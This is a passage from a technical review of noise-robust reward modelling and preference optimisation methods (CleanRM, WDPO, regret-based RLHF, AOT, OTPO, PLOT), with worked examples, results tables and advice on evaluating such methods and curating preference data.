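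However, the printed objective compares individual labels rather than averages, which defeats its purpose. Clean labels are exactly 0 or 1, but for any valid flip rates, a label of 1 is recovered as 1 or more, and a label of 0 as 0 or less. Raising a flip rate therefore moves the recovered label further from both clean values and increases the transport cost of every match. Before rescaling, setting both rates to zero minimizes this cost whatever the clean labels are, which turns CleanRM into ordinary training.

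Rescaling the costs doesn't fix this. When all flip rates are equal, the rescaled label costs are the same at a flip rate of 20% as at zero, so the objective can't be used to distinguish the two rates.

Pan and colleagues prove that CleanRM finds the right rates, but only if the recovered labels come to match the true preferences around each answer. Their proof replaces each recovered label with its average over possible flips for a known true preference, whereas training uses single noisy labels whose true preferences are unknown. CleanRM still performs well in their experiments, perhaps because the code does something the formulas omit, or because early stopping preserves useful rates that the network would eventually lose. Anyone who implements the method should check the estimated rates on data with known flips before trusting them.

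A developer who audits some existing labels has both the original and the corrected label for each audited answer, which shows where flips occurred. A classifier trained on those answers could predict the flip rates for the rest directly, without a transport plan. CleanRM can't use this information because its clean set consists of answers that never had a noisy label.

### The corrected loss with unequal rates

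CleanRM's loss extends the unbiased correction described earlier to rates that differ by answer and direction. If ℓ₁ is the loss against a label of 1 and ℓ₀ the loss against a label of 0, the corrected losses are

for a recorded 1: ((1 − ε₀) · ℓ₁ − ε₁ · ℓ₀) / (1 − ε₁ − ε₀)

for a recorded 0: ((1 − ε₁) · ℓ₀ − ε₀ · ℓ₁) / (1 − ε₁ − ε₀)

Suppose ε₁ is 30%, ε₀ is 10% and the model predicts 0.8 for a good answer. The ordinary losses are ℓ₁ = 0.22 and ℓ₀ = 1.61. The corrected loss is −0.47 if the recorded label is right and 1.84 if it is flipped. Its average is 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.84 = 0.22, which equals the clean loss ℓ₁.

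Like the version with a single flip rate, this loss has no lower bound. It still worked better than correcting the model's predictions in CleanRM's experiments, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues found the reverse when they compared the two approaches on preference pairs. CleanRM trains a small network on frozen embeddings with early stopping, which makes it less able to keep lowering the loss indefinitely, so its result may not carry over to a full reward model.

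### CleanRM's results

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM with more realistic noise. They trained a reward model on the clean labels and made each label's chance of flipping depend on that model's prediction. The table shows mean squared error on clean test labels. TrainRef, another method that uses clean labels, was the strongest competitor.

| Method | Uses clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
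|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.065 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.057 |
| CleanRM, one flip rate for all answers | Yes | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| CleanRM, corrected predictions | Yes | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.066 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

Without using any clean labels, SelectiveRM did almost as well as TrainRef. Its errors were close to those reported in its paper, so it can handle at least one kind of instance-dependent noise. CleanRM did better still. Replacing its separate flip rates with a single rate removed most of the gain, which suggests that the estimated rates contain useful information despite the problem with the objective.

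The noise may have suited CleanRM, though. The shared set-up suggests that the model that generated the flips used the same frozen embeddings as CleanRM. If so, the flip rates were a smooth function of the inputs to CleanRM's network, which may not be true of human errors. CleanRM also had a higher average absolute error than several competitors. On HelpSteer, its error was 0.163, against 0.076 for the best method. That is not necessarily a fault, because absolute error rewards confident predictions even where the truth is uncertain.

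The safety gains were larger than in the SelectiveRM paper. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B gave safe replies to 79.4% of HarmBench prompts with CleanRM, 74.9% with TrainRef, 72.7% with SelectiveRM and 66.5% with ordinary training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures in the same order were 69.6%, 66.7%, 64.8% and 52.2%. CleanRM also scored highest on the other two jailbreak tests. These runs again lasted 20 steps, and refusals counted as safe.

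### How many clean labels it needs

The main experiments reserved 5% of the training data as clean labels. If the training sets were the same size as in the earlier Cleanlab table, 5% is about 1,400 answers for HelpSteer, 4,900 for UltraFeedback and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

Pan and colleagues then tried smaller clean sets. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the full clean set, or 3% of the training data, which would be roughly 2,900 answers. The extra labels made almost no difference at a flip rate of 5% but a clear difference at 15%. On PKU-SafeRLHF with 20% of labels flipped, performance stayed nearly flat as the clean set grew from a fifth of its full size to the whole. With about 1,200 clean labels, 1% of the data, the reward model explained more than 80% of the variance in the test labels, as much as it did with the full set in the main experiment.

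That could mean CleanRM needs very few clean labels, or that the clean labels contribute little. A run with shuffled clean labels would distinguish the two, because CleanRM should perform much worse if it relies on those labels to calibrate its flip rates.

The evaluation also lacks a reward model trained on the clean labels alone, which is the baseline that matters most to a developer. Several thousand correct labels may be enough to train a small network on good frozen embeddings. If that model performed nearly as well as CleanRM, the noisy labels and the transport plan would be adding little, and the money would be better spent on a larger audit.

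## Transport for shifted preferences, reward distributions and tokens

SelectiveRM and CleanRM use transport to handle label errors. Researchers have also applied it to preferences that differ between training and use, to the scores of a whole batch of answers, and to the individual tokens of an answer. Most of these other methods take the labels as given, so any protection against wrong labels is a side effect.

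### Preferences outside the dataset

A developer may collect accurate labels from one group of people and then release the model to another group with different tastes. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, designed Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) for this problem. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures the cost of the cheapest transport plan that turns one into the other. WDPO trains for the worst distribution P within a distance ρ of the training distribution P₀:

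minimise over models the largest average loss under any P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ

Kullback-Leibler robust training can only reweight the recorded examples. A Wasserstein limit also lets them move to nearby points, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, so the worst case can include prompts that nobody collected. The transport cost determines which points count as nearby. A badly specified cost can make such a method fail, according to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026).

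Searching all those distributions during training is impractical, so Xu, Vemuri and colleagues use an approximation for small ρ:

average loss + ρ · √(average of ‖∇L‖²)

Here ∇L is the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its input, not the model's parameters. It measures how fast the loss rises when the example moves. Within a limited budget, moving each example in proportion to its gradient raises the loss most, which gives the formula. If three pairs have gradients of size 1, 1 and 4, their root mean square is √6 ≈ 2.45, and ρ = 0.1 adds 0.245 to the loss. Text is discrete, so a developer has to take this gradient with respect to something continuous, such as token embeddings.

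The penalty can help or hurt when labels are flipped. The size of the gradient is the pair's usual weight in training, σ(−s), times the sensitivity of the reward gap s to the input, so the penalty falls mainly on pairs whose labels contradict the model. The model can reduce the penalty by fitting those labels, which is harmful if they are flipped. It can also do so by giving similar inputs more similar rewards, which makes isolated errors harder to memorise.

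The exact objective is worse for noisy data because each example includes its label, so the worst case can change labels too. Like DPO-PRO, it then shrinks gaps that flipped labels have already made too small. In the central example, if the limit allows another 20% of the labels to change, A's share falls from 74% to 54% and the fitted gap falls from 1.05 to 0.16. *TPO* (2026) classifies WDPO as protection against distribution shift, and robust DPO and Dr. DPO as remedies for noise.

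WDPO handled shifted preferences well, as it was designed to. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that shifted towards anger. DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones and much worse as they moved away, while WDPO's performance stayed stable. In a second test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and WDPO beat DPO on all five qualities scored, including three that were not used in training.

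The gains on standard benchmarks were smaller. For Llama-3.2-3B, WDPO raised the instruction-following score from 0.55 to 0.62 and changed the other five scores by at most 0.02. The Kullback-Leibler version, which only reweights examples, reached 0.74 on instruction following, so moving examples had no advantage there. Reward models supplied the preferences in all three tests, and the researchers flipped no labels.

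WDPO may also need more data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the error in its parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and four times as much for DPO. They leave open whether a better proof would remove the difference.

### How much caution a reward model can take

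*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies worst-case training to both the reward model and the language model, with the aim of handling unfamiliar prompts. It measures the distance between two distributions by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This measure ignores how similar two examples are.

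Within each batch, the worst-case weighting moves a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two lowest-loss pairs lose all their weight and the highest-loss pair's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3. In a batch of 64 with the same ρ, the highest-loss pair gets about 14 times its usual weight. If 20% of the labels are flipped and the model already ranks most pairs correctly, that pair almost certainly has a flipped label.

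The table shows RewardBench accuracy for Gemma 2B reward models trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, averaged over five runs. Chat-Hard is the RewardBench category with the subtlest differences between chat answers.

| ρ | Average | Reasoning | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
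| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best setting improves the average by 0.6 points, which is about one standard error, and scores rise on reasoning but fall on Chat-Hard. Doubling ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the average by 12 points. At ρ = 1, each training step uses only the hardest pair in the batch, and the reward model does worse than guessing. The standard error of the average also rises from 0.4 to 8.7 points. Unified-Feedback presumably contains label errors, and concentrating training on them may explain part of the drop.

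DPO tolerated much larger values of ρ, so a value that works for DPO could make a reward model much less accurate. DPO's accuracy on Unified-Feedback rose from 60.9% to 64.5% at ρ = 1. On HHH-Alignment, it rose from 69.2% to 70.6% at ρ = 0.8, then fell to 64.5% at ρ = 1. Protection against unfamiliar prompts would not explain the gain on Unified-Feedback, which is familiar data, so the reweighting must have had another effect too.

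### Regret instead of worst-case reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the trained reward model alone and adjust its scores during reinforcement learning. They consider every reward function that could be true if the scores for each prompt are wrong by at most δ in total. Standard robust training would maximise the lowest reward the language model could get under any of these functions. Their method minimises the largest possible regret:

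minimise over π the largest value of (best achievable reward under r − reward of π under r)

Here π is the language model and r is any of the plausible reward functions. Both terms use the same r, so the language model isn't penalised for a reward function under which every answer is bad.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reward-model scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ = 1. Without a KL penalty, ordinary training would put all the probability on the first answer. Maximising the worst-case reward splits it equally between the first two, even though the first has a higher score. Minimising regret gives the first answer 75% and the second 25%. This last rule sets a threshold t so that the scores above t exceed it by a total of δ, which gives t = 1.25 here. Each answer other than the best gets a probability of (score − t)/δ if its score is above t and zero otherwise, and the best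 answer gets the rest.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the practical method samples a group of them and adds a bonus to each reward. The bonus is largest for high-scoring answers that the language model is unlikely to write. The value of δ grows as the language model drifts from its starting point and the reward model becomes less reliable.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from HH-RLHF. The reward model ranked 85.7% of pairs the same way as a separate gold reward model. The table shows each method's highest gain in gold reward, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods, and they added the bonus to GRPO.

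| Method | Peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| Regret, fixed δ and one bonus per group | 1.17 |
| Regret, growing δ and shared bonus | 1.43 |

Maximising the worst-case reward did much worse than using no protection. The simpler regret method also did worse than GRPO, so the gain depends on how the bonus is implemented as well as on the use of regret. The comparison doesn't include a run with the usual KL penalty, which also limits drift. The researchers used the gold reward model to calibrate δ and tune other settings, and a developer could do something similar only with a trusted set of judgements.

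The method can reduce the effect of wrong labels because it guards against reward errors whatever their cause, but it can't identify which scores are wrong. In the earlier dataset where a quarter of the pairs are misleading, the fluent false answer leads by 0.32. With δ = 1, minimising regret gives that answer 66% of the probability, while maximising the worst-case reward gives it 50%. Maximising the worst-case reward does better here because the reward model's ranking is wrong. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that minimising regret does at least as well when the ranking is right, but in that case always choosing the top-ranked answer would beat both.

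### Sorting scores

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduces Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), which compares all the good answers in a batch with all the bad ones, rather than comparing the two answers in each pair as DPO does. AOT scores each answer by log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), as in DPO but without the factor β. It aims for first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that every quantile of the good scores is at least as high as the same quantile of the bad scores.

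AOT measures how far a batch is from this goal by finding the transport plan between the two sets of scores that minimizes the total loss. Matching a good score u with a bad score v gives the ordinary loss, log(1 + exp(−β(u − v))). Because the scores are single numbers and this loss is convex, sorting both lists and matching them in order, from lowest to highest, gives the optimal plan.

Suppose the good answers score 0, 2 and 3 and the bad ones score −1, 1 and 2.5.

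| Rank | Good score | Bad score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With β = 1, the losses for these matches are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.47, which total 1.10. Matching 0 with 2.5 and 3 with −1 instead would raise the total to 2.91, because the gap of −2.5 adds far more loss than the gap of 4 removes. Every gap in the table is positive, so the good scores dominate the bad ones. Yet the good answer that scores 0 is below two of the three bad answers. If one of those two responds to the same prompt, the model ranks that pair incorrectly, and AOT doesn't detect the mistake.

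This version of AOT needs no preference pairs, so it suits pointwise feedback. A second version calculates log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) for every preference pair, under both the model being trained and the starting model, and sorts the two lists. Training then pushes each quantile of the trained model's list above the same quantile of the starting model's list.

### What a swapped label does to the sorted lists

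Swapping the labels of the good answer that scores 3 and the bad answer that scores −1 changes the good list to −1, 0 and 2 and the bad list to 1, 2.5 and 3. The gaps become −2, −2.5 and −1, so one swap reverses all three. The damage is limited because sorting affects only the strength of each answer's pull. The direction still depends on the answer's own label, so the four correctly labelled answers still move the right way, with more force than before. The mislabelled answers have pulls of 0.73 and 0.88, whereas both would have a pull of 0.98 if they formed a pair in DPO.

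The difference is larger in a big batch. In the earlier case, every pair has a correct gap of 3 and 20% of the labels are flipped. If all good answers score 3 and all bad ones score 0, the bottom fifth of the "good" list consists of mislabelled bad answers, which AOT matches with correctly labelled bad answers at a gap of 0. The top fifth of the "bad" list consists of mislabelled good answers, which are matched with correctly labelled good answers, also at a gap of 0. The middle 60% of matches have a gap of 3. Because its gap is 0 rather than -3, a mislabelled answer has a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.95. Flipped labels account for about 44% of the total pull, compared with 83% in ordinary training.

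AOT therefore gives some protection against random flips, although Melnyk and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. But in this batch the loss keeps falling as the scores of good and bad answers move apart, so the model loses information about how strong each preference is, as it does with the sigmoid loss. The calculation also assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, but the APLOT example showed that they aren't. AOT does not protect against errors that most annotators share, and Melnyk and colleagues warn that it may amplify biases in its training data.

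The AOT researchers trained Merlinite-7B, a variant of Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval, the unpaired version of AOT won 31.3% of comparisons and the paired version 29.9%, against 27.4% for DPO and 17.1% for the starting model. Scores on six other benchmarks were about the same as DPO's. AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so AOT's lead of 2.5 to 3.9 points over DPO could be due to chance. Larger batches improved AOT's results, as expected for a method that compares distributions. The same sorting could be used to train a reward model on its own scores, but the researchers trained only language models.

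### Matching the tokens of two answers

OTPO also starts from DPO but reweights the tokens within each answer. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO lets irrelevant words influence the loss too much. They assume that the content most relevant to a question tends to appear in both answers, so OTPO is meant to emphasise what the answers share. In their example, one answer says the capital of France is Paris and adds a remark about art and history, while the other mentions Paris and then lists famous writers born there.

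1. Take the last hidden state of every token in both answers.
2. Set the cost of matching token i of the chosen answer with token j of the rejected one to the distance between their hidden states.
3. Find an unbalanced transport plan. Each token starts with a mass of 1, but the plan can move more or less than that at a price, so tokens with no close match end up with little mass.
4. Add up the mass that each token sends or receives, and rescale these sums so that the weights in each answer total the length of the shorter answer.
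5. Multiply each token's contribution to the DPO score by its weight.

If the chosen answer has three tokens with masses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the rejected answer has two tokens, the chosen answer's tokens get weights of 1, 0.67 and 0.33, which add up to 2.

OTPO's token weights can't correct a flipped label. Swapping the labels exchanges the rows and columns of the cost table, but every token keeps its weight and only the sign of the reward gap changes. PORT weights tokens by the model's own probabilities and does respond to a swap. OTPO may also reduce the influence of the most important words, since an invented citation in one answer may have no close match in the other. When two answers open identically, the shared tokens have the same hidden states and contribute equally to both scores, so they cancel out but still use up part of the fixed total weight.

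OTPO reduces the advantage of long answers because it gives both answers in a pair the same total weight. The table shows how much of the improvement this explains, based on AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Token weights | Corrected for length | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, every token counts as 1 | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Equal totals, spread evenly | 52.6% | 46.4% |
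| Equal totals, by cosine similarity | 53.3% | 46.1% |
| Equal totals, by transport (OTPO) | 53.4% | 47.6% |

About 85% of OTPO's gain over DPO in the length-corrected score comes from giving the two answers equal total weight. Transport adds another 0.8 points, only 0.1 more than simple similarity weights add. OTPO's answers were 17% shorter than DPO's, which explains why its uncorrected win rate is lower. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.6% before training to 70.5% with OTPO, compared with 75.0% with DPO.

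Li, Huzhang and colleagues also compared OTPO with other methods on HelpSteer2 prompts, without adding label errors. OTPO's length-corrected win rate was 29.6%, against 28.7% for robust DPO, 28.6% for both conservative DPO and AOT, and 27.9% for DPO. AOT led DPO by much less here than in its own paper. Two experts also judged 50 answers. They preferred OTPO's answers to the starting model's 62% and 64% of the time, and DPO's to the starting model's 46% and 50% of the time. With so few questions, each of these rates has a margin of error of about 14 points.

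### PLOT and its target distribution

*PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) matches the language model's output with a single target distribution over the model's whole vocabulary. To build the target, it takes the difference between each token's frequency in chosen and rejected answers, subtracts the lowest difference from every token's value so that none is negative, and rescales the values to add up to 1. It then multiplies the transport cost from the model's output distribution to this target by 8 and adds the result to the loss of DPO, AOT or another method.

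Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "sorry", "sure" and "the", which make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the chosen text and 10%, 40% and 50% of the rejected text. Subtracting the rejected shares from the chosen shares gives 0.2, −0.2 and 0. Adding 0.2 to each gives 0.4, 0 and 0.2, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a target of 67%, 0% and 33%.

Random flips barely affect this target. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplies all three differences by 0.6, which the rescaling undoes, so the target is still 67%, 0% and 33%. The flips still harm the main loss, though. Errors that depend on a response's content do change the target. For example, if annotators wrongly prefer confident answers, confident words gain a larger share.

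In a real vocabulary, the formula leaves very little preference information in the target. If n is the number of tokens, dᵢ the difference for token i and m the size of the largest negative difference, the target share is

(1 + dᵢ/m) / n

A token that is equally common in chosen and rejected answers gets a 1/n share of the target. If the largest positive and negative differences are about the same size, the most favoured token gets only 2/n, or about 0.0016% in a vocabulary of 128,000. The target is then close to uniform, and pushing a model's output towards it would mostly encourage random words. The code may restrict the target to tokens that appear in the data, but most of those tokens would still have nearly equal shares.

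The cost is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. To make the problem one-dimensional, Zhu, Bai and colleagues replace each token's embedding vector with the vector's length, and set the cost of matching two tokens to the difference between their vectors' lengths. Words with opposite meanings can have embeddings of the same length, so moving probability from one to the other can have zero cost.

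Zhu, Bai and colleagues nevertheless report that adding PLOT lowered the success rate of jailbreak attacks for all three language models and all four training methods they tried. On HarmBench, adding it to DPO for Llama-3.2-3B lowered the success rate of one type of attack from 25.8% to 16.9% and of another from 8.5% to 4.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on example answers alone, it lowered the success rate of a third type from 53.4% to 49.2%. A control run with a completely uniform target would show whether the token frequencies contribute to these gains.

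## Testing whether a robust method helped, and whether better data would help more

Many of the experiments described so far lack a control run, so a method's gains could have more than one explanation. A developer who tries a robust method can rule out the most likely alternative explanations by taking six steps, in this order.

| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Tune an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model as carefully as the robust one | The method helped, when a better learning rate would have done the same |
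| 2. Train both with several random seeds | The method helped, when one run was lucky |
| 3. Test on pairs whose labels someone has checked separately | The ordinary model is better, when it only repeats the annotators' errors |
| 4. Add flips that depend on difficulty or length, as well as uniform ones | The method copes with human errors, when it copes only with random ones |
| 5. Repeat the comparison without added flips | The method resists noise, when it improves training in general |
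| 6. Use both reward models for best-of-N or reinforcement learning | The language model's answers will improve, when only test accuracy has |

### The baseline and the seeds

Tuning alone can change a reward model's score by more than most robust methods do. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models from the same language model on the same data, varying only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 on the paper's benchmark, a harder successor to RewardBench in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Robust losses change the size of the gradients, so each loss needs its own search over these settings, with the same number of trials and on pairs kept apart from the final test.

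The baseline should also get the same computing time as the robust method. Geometric anchoring roughly doubles the time per training step, so *Learning Where It Matters* gave its baseline, SimPO, a second pass over the data. SimPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.1% to 33.0%, still below the 35.7% that anchoring reached in one pass.

The same paper shows how much a single run's score depends on chance. With three further seeds, SimPO scored 30.4%, 30.9% and 33.0%, a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If two equally good methods both varied that much, the new one would lead by two points or more in about 15% of single-run comparisons, but in only 4% of comparisons of three-run averages. Anchoring scored 33.9%, 34.3% and 35.3%, so its worst run beat SimPO's best. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The seed used while developing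 anchoring had given 35.7%, more than any of the later three, which is a good reason to leave development runs out of the average.

The size of the test set also limits precision. If two reward models disagree on 100 of 1,000 test pairs, one of them has to be right on about 60 of those 100 before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Which labels to check, and which to flip

Testing on the original annotators' labels can make the worse reward model score higher. In the earlier dataset, a quarter of the pairs contain a fluent false answer that gets 58% of the labels. A reward model that puts the better answer first in every pair agrees with 74% of the labels, while one that has learned to rank the fluent false answers first agrees with 78%.

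Malik and colleagues checked their labels differently depending on the task. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked whether each answer complied. For mathematics, the researchers verified every example by hand. For factual questions, two language models judged which answer was accurate, and the researchers removed the roughly 30% of examples on which the models disagreed. The factual labels are probably the least reliable, because two language models can share a mistake.

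When adding flips, it helps to keep the total fixed and change only where they fall. A 20% flip rate could mean any of the following:

- every label has a 20% chance of being reversed;
- 40% of labels flip in the closest third of pairs and 10% elsewhere;
- 40% of the labels that favour the longer answer flip, if those make up half of all labels;
- 60% flip in a misleading quarter of the pairs and about 7% elsewhere.

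The last version matters because it makes the wrong answer the majority choice in some pairs. Label flips that depend on answer length can also reverse which method does better, as they did when Dr. DPO fell behind DPO.

To estimate how much a robust method resists noise, we can measure its lead over a standard method with added label flips and subtract its lead without them. On HH-RLHF, Dr. DPO led DPO by 1.3 points with 20% of labels flipped at random and by 2.9 points with no added flips, so the comparison gives no sign of special resistance to noise. This estimate is rough because flips tend to shrink all differences between methods. Public datasets also contain errors, so even the run without added flips doesn't use clean labels.

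### Benchmark scores and better answers

Testing a reward model by running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. For best-of-N, a benchmark score is a fairly safe substitute. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on tasks including mathematics, code and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

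The results were different with reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, and averaged its scores over nine tasks. The language model's average score before this training was 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
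| Three built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the language models trained with them differ by at most 1.2. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at best-of-N, but it barely improved the language model. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated across all 17 runs, is 0.72, but it falls to −0.72 without the three reward models trained on flipped labels. Low benchmark scores therefore identified the badly damaged reward models, but among the rest, higher scores tended to go with worse results.

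Malik and colleagues attribute the break mainly to lineage. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but had different later training, and reward models tend to score answers from related models higher. The researchers advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. For a test of a robust method, this means building both reward models on the language model they will be used to train.

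A reward model can still improve a language model from a different model family. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a Qwen language model separately with each of four reward models. A Llama-based reward model worked best, raising the average score on four chat benchmarks from 40.0 to 52.3. With both this model and a Llama model, the reward models' ranking on reward-model benchmarks matched the ranking of the resulting language models, but four reward models from one developer are a small sample.

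Other correlations are mostly weaker. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the quality of the language models trained with them. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to separate good judges from bad. A score that included a check of the judge's reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 on the same benchmark.

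*PRMB* (2026) tested reward models on counselling conversations and found that best-of-N results had a rank correlation of 0.63 with scores on RewardBench 2 and 0.70 with scores on its own specialised benchmark. The reported significance levels imply that it tested only nine reward models, which is too few for the difference to mean much. The study also measured quality by similarity to a counsellor's reply, which penalises good answers that take a different approach.

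Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained some judges to reason before giving a verdict and others to give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. Each judge then compared new stories from a language model during that model's DPO training. But in seven of eight matched settings, the language model trained with the verdict-only judge wrote better stories.

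Whether a method appears to help can also depend on when training stops, so developers should compare whole training curves rather than single checkpoints. In one case, training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writing model trained with this judge peaked at a rating of 803 but then fell to 501. At the same step, the writing model trained with the untrained judge was rated higher, at 542.

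This evidence is limited because the gold reward model that rated the stories was itself a verdict-only judge, and it may share biases with the verdict-only judges that its ratings favoured. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the reasoning judges' worse results.

### Why an error can do no harm

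Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a partial explanation for these weak links. In the simplest version of their model, reinforcement learning strengthens an answer at a rate equal to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a language model writes a poor answer 50% of the time, a mediocre one 45% and an excellent one 5%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.275. The probability of a mediocre answer initially grows at a rate of 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.275) = 0.101, and that of an excellent one at 0.05 × (1 − 0.275) = 0.036, so training first moves the model towards mediocre answers and can leave it there for a long time.

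If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.05, the excellent answer's probability grows at a rate of 0.048, and the mediocre answer's shrinks at 0.023. This error makes the reward model less accurate but speeds up the improvement. Other errors, such as a wrong score for an answer the language model hardly ever writes, make almost no difference.

The theory covers a single prompt and a greatly simplified language model. In experiments with real language models, measures that weighted errors by their likely harm usually predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak. The theory also suggests changing the third step to draw the test answers from the language model that the reward model will train, because a benchmark made of other models' answers may count errors that never matter.

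### What a second and third opinion buy

A robust loss needs no new labels, but it also adds no information about which answer is better. The obvious way to buy that information is to ask more people. If three people label a pair independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

Taking the majority of three labels per pair roughly halves the error rate at three times the cost. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time, gives the same majorities at 2.32 times the cost. Five labels per pair would reduce the error rate to 5.8%.

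For training data, though, the same money may do more if it is spent on new pairs. By the earlier rule that each label is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one, 300,000 pairs with one label each are worth about 108,000 clean labels. Collecting three labels for each of 100,000 pairs and keeping the majority choice gives the equivalent of about 63,000, partly because majority voting turns 2–1 and 3–0 votes into the same label. Voting makes more sense when pairs are scarce, when the model is memorising errors, or when the labels are for a test set.

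By the same rule, one label from an expert who is wrong 5% of the time is worth (0.9/0.6)² = 2.25 labels from ordinary annotators, who are wrong 20% of the time. If errors are random, an expert who charges five times as much is therefore poor value.

This calculation changes when labelers tend to make the same errors. In the dataset with the misleading quarter, suppose each pair has one right answer. Taking the majority of three votes cuts the error rate in the easier pairs from about 7% to 1%, but raises it in the misleading quarter from 60% to 65%. The overall rate falls from 20% to 17.2%, and with five votes it is 17.3%. Here the expert may be worth paying for whatever they charge, since no number of hurried labels will reveal which answer is false. Where people have different preferences, a majority vote removes the minority's preference rather than an error.

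### Curated data against raw data

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, the largest published test of better labels, collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. It trained every model in its series with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

The curation worked in two stages.

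1. People verified a set of pairs, using search engines and AI assistants where needed. A reward model trained on the data so far then took a test on the verified pairs. For each pair, the system looked for similar unverified ones, up to eight where the model was wrong and fewer where it was right and confident. Language models labelled these, with similar human-verified pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this eight times.
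2. For the remaining millions, two reward models checked the labels, one of them trained only on human-verified pairs. Where the original labels failed the checks, the researchers set the pairs aside and later tried some with the labels reversed.

When people checked samples from the second stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels the system kept and 92% of those it reversed.

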